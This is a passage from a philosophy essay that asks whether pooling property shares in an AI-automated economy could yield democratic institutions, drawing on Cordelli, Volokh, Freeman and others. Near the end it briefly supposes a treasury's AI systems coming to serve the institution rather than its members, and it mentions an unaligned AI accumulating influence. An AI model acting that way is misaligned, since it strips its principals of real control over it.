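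*What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026), a critical review of Cordelli's book, explains why she thinks the institution must be a representative democracy. A benevolent dictator isn't enough, in her view, because people should help to shape the rules they live under. Choosing rulers by lot would treat everyone equally, but it would leave most people with neither an active part in governing nor a representative. This is a difficulty for Christiano's proposal to concentrate influence through lotteries. Owners might reasonably draw lots for control of a telescope or an unclaimed star, but on Cordelli's view the winner of the star would gain no authority over anyone else who lived there.

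Cordelli applied the argument to governments that hand their work to private firms. One of her examples is WorkOpts, a company that several American states paid to deliver welfare services. Its contract required it to serve 1,200 people a year and find jobs for at least 10% of them, while its parent company required an 8% profit. Caseworkers ended up spending drastically less time with each person. Cordelli also objects that the managers, though they kept to the contract, decided how to treat people partly to meet a profit target, which no citizen had reason to accept as a basis for those decisions.

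Cordelli also thinks the damage accumulates. A government that hires firms because it lacks skilled staff will struggle to supervise the firms, so it hires other firms to supervise them, and its own staff forget how to do the work. Past some point the people have given up governing themselves, and she doesn't think a majority has the right to vote for that.

Volokh, a legal scholar sympathetic to Locke, rejects most of this. If private organisations hold no public hearings and keep no public records, the government can make both a condition of the contract, and a firm that dislikes the conditions needn't apply. He adds that public employees can also be lazy or enjoy bullying the people they serve. He also argues that existing democracies fall far short of Cordelli's standard, which requires citizens to argue in good faith and no group to be permanently outvoted. He was writing early in Donald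 Trump's second term, and thought that each half of the United States saw the other half as evil. If neither arrangement meets the standard, he says, we are choosing between two illegitimate options, and Cordelli's theory gives us no way to judge which is worse.

The comparison with real governments is fair, and a treasury with open books and equal votes could easily treat people better than a corrupt state does. The reply about contracts works less well here than it does against Cordelli. Volokh has in mind a government that can write the terms, refuse to renew, or pass a new law if something goes wrong. Owners who build their own institution in place of a government have no other party to hold them to a contract. They would have to impose the hearings and public records on themselves, and people outside the institution could do nothing if they stopped.

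### Whether consent is a better foundation

Libertarians can reply that the treasury has the actual agreement of its members, which no existing state has. Most citizens never agreed to be governed, but were born in a state and taxed by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, libertarians hold that people may be forced to respect others' liberty but not to serve others' good.

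Libertarians have replied in different ways to Freeman's charge that their view isn't liberal. Walter Block's *Illiberal Libertarians*, which adds "and a good thing too" to Freeman's title, accepts this and defends the view with the rule that adults may do as they please so long as they don't aggress against another person or their property. *Liberal Libertarians* argues that Freeman confused liberty with absolute rights of property and contract, and that a libertarian can be a liberal by valuing more than those rights. D'Amato (2017), in *Understanding the Feudal Order*, concedes that feudalism was in a significant sense private and contractual, but denies that this makes it libertarian.

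Consent is a strong argument when the treasury spends its members' money on their own projects. If 99 people agree to build an observatory, a stranger has no claim to a vote on its design. But the members' consent doesn't justify rules that bind outsiders, who haven't agreed to them.

Freeman adds that libertarians rely on many duties that nobody agreed to. If Ruth owns a galaxy, everyone else has to stay off it, whether or not they consented. Contracts can create such duties too. In his example, a young woman signs herself into slavery and then runs away. If the law treats her contract as binding, anyone who shelters her is receiving stolen property. Only two people made the agreement, but everyone else must help enforce it or at least stand aside. Because agreements can bind outsiders in this way, liberals let society decide which ones to enforce.

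This rests on the disagreement between Locke and Kant over whether people can have property rights before any common institution exists. If they can, the treasury gets its authority from the owners who contribute their property to it. If they can't, people have nothing settled to contribute until an institution that represents everybody has decided what belongs to whom. Philosophers haven't resolved this, but part of the question is practical.

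### What has to exist before anyone can pool

In the exchange with Davidson, Kulveit argued that if people come to live on investments or on taxes collected from others, the state becomes more important to them, because it enforces ownership and collects taxes. Davidson asked why it would be *more* important, since property already depends entirely on the state. Davidson granted the point for people who would live on tax money, but thought many would own capital and not need tax money.

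Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that a person with a job can survive losing their savings. Suppose a new government confiscates all savings. A nurse who earns $60,000 a year and has $100,000 saved loses less than two years' pay and keeps her salary. A pensioner who lives on $60,000 a year from investments loses their entire income. Davidson is right that the law protects both of them today, but wages are a second source of support that a government can't quickly take away, and automation would remove it.

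Having the treasury protect owners' titles would not solve this, because somebody has to protect the titles while the owners are still negotiating, or there will be nothing to put into the treasury. If each owner's own AI does it, people hold what they can defend, and Ruth can defend more than anyone. If a state does it, the owners are pooling inside an existing political community whose laws have already decided what they own.

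No one owns the distant galaxies, and a rule is still needed to determine whether title goes to whoever arrives first, to whoever buys a claim, or to everyone equally. Rules for owning galaxies would be at least as elaborate as modern company or patent law, and Freeman doubts that such rules could evolve without a legislature. Even if they did, nobody would have the authority to revise them when they stopped working.

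The need for a rule matters to Nozick's comparison of taxing earnings to forced labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Redistribution* (2004) discusses a government that takes a flat from one family and gives it to another. Whether this wrongs the first family depends on what claim they had to it. They may have stolen the flat, or they may own a time-share that lets them live there for two months a year. Similarly, some employers withhold income tax before the worker receives the money, and it would be odd to think this morally different from collecting the same tax afterwards.

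So if a founding rule granted Ruth a galaxy on condition that a tenth of its output went to a common fund, the fund would take nothing from her by collecting that tenth, because she would never have owned it. A defender of shares can reply that people plan around what they hold, and that planning would be impossible if a majority kept changing the conditions. That is a good reason to keep the rules stable, whether or not they include a tax.

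### Majorities that can tax and majorities that can seize

Christiano suggests that a majority might tax savers. To bring the unaligned AI in his example back from about 9% of the long-run influence to 1%, humans would have to take about 89% of what it saves and save that themselves. The humans in the example can do this only because they can govern the AI as well as compete with it, a power that owning their own shares would not give them.

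That suggestion, like his remark that a majority can simply stop a minority, implies that political power is a source of influence alongside property. What an owner's share can buy then depends on the rules the majority makes.

This helps democrats less than it may seem. Christiano measures the size of a group by the resources it controls, so the "majority" in his example is the side with 99% of the resources. Among humans, that might be a small number of very rich people. If Ruth held 51 units, she would be the majority by herself, and she could stop the other 99 people from doing something *she* thought bad.

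Equal votes give ordinary people power only if something makes institutions respect them. At present, governments do so partly because the law requires it and partly because they need people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will remove that need, only the law will be left. A pooled institution would likewise depend on its charter to guarantee equal votes, and its largest contributors might one day prefer to ignore it.

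### Equal shares at the start

Most of these difficulties come from Ruth's larger share, so the obvious repair is to give everyone an equal one. If each of the hundred owners begins with one unit, votes by contribution and votes by head are the same. Nobody has a veto, and even owners who care little for the treasury's choices have little reason to stay out, since joining would multiply their one unit by a hundred.

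Equal shares wouldn't stay equal. Suppose every share earns 5% a year, and 50 of 100 owners reinvest everything while the other 50 spend half of what they earn. After a century the savers would hold 92% of the total, purely because they saved more. If votes were weighted by contribution, the savers would then decide the outcome.

The critic of *AI 2040* proposed a ban on selling claims, which would prevent a quick sell-off but not this slow drift. The ban would also need an enforcer, who might have other motives. Bennett and colleagues describe a tenth-century Byzantine emperor who, after a run of bad winters, forbade poor peasants to sell their land to nobles. He presented the law as protection for the poor, but he probably also wanted to keep the land away from aristocrats rich enough to challenge him.

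Dividing the shares only once would not work in the long run, because new people are born. If the hundred owners have a hundred children and every child is to get an equal share, each owner must give up half unless some shares were held in reserve. The simplest arrangement would be a common fund in which everyone alive has one stake that pays an income, carries one vote, and ends when its holder dies. People could pool the income however they liked.

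A stake in computing power could work the same way. Each person, including newcomers, would receive an equal allotment of computer time every year, rather than a number of computers once. A person who wasted this year's allotment would get another next year. Other kinds of wealth could still grow unequal, since someone who used their allotment to buy a mine would keep the mine. The allotment's value would also depend on whether whoever ran the computers kept their promise to provide it.

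A fund that keeps everyone's stake equal, admits newcomers and forbids even fair sales is already a common institution with power over its members, and most owners would belong to it before they pooled anything. It would be democratic because of the rule that everyone alive has one stake and one vote, and somebody would have had to impose that rule on people like Ruth.

### Which objections pooling answers

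Pooling shares does answer the complaint that a future of owners must be one of private estates. The valley's two thousand families, who held equal shares, could have founded a council to keep their language alive and voted in it as equals, and everyone the council governed would have been a member. When the people affected are also the owners and their holdings are roughly equal, an institution built from shares can be as democratic as a town meeting, provided that enough of them pay.

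The objection that the rich would rule is harder to answer. Owners can adopt equal votes, admit people who contribute nothing, and give up the right to withdraw. But the largest owners would lose the most from each of these rules, and their refusal is the one that matters. Some would accept out of conviction, as rich people have sometimes supported taxes on themselves, but a defender of shares who counts on this is relying on the owners' good will.

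Pooling doesn't answer the objection that wealth is a poor basis for a say over the future. People with no share can't pool, and they get a voice only if owners give them one or a government requires it. Pooling also still needs an enforcer, since the shares have to be secure before anyone can contribute them. Votes in the treasury would give members little influence if its AI systems came to serve the institution instead of its members, which is the kind of ownership without control that Kulveit warned about.

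Defenders could more modestly propose keeping existing democratic governments, with equal votes and the power to tax, and letting owners pool whatever they like within the law. Volokh's answer to Cordelli works in that case, because a legislature can set and change the conditions for private institutions. Shares would then pay for much of common life, and people who own nothing could still vote on the rules.
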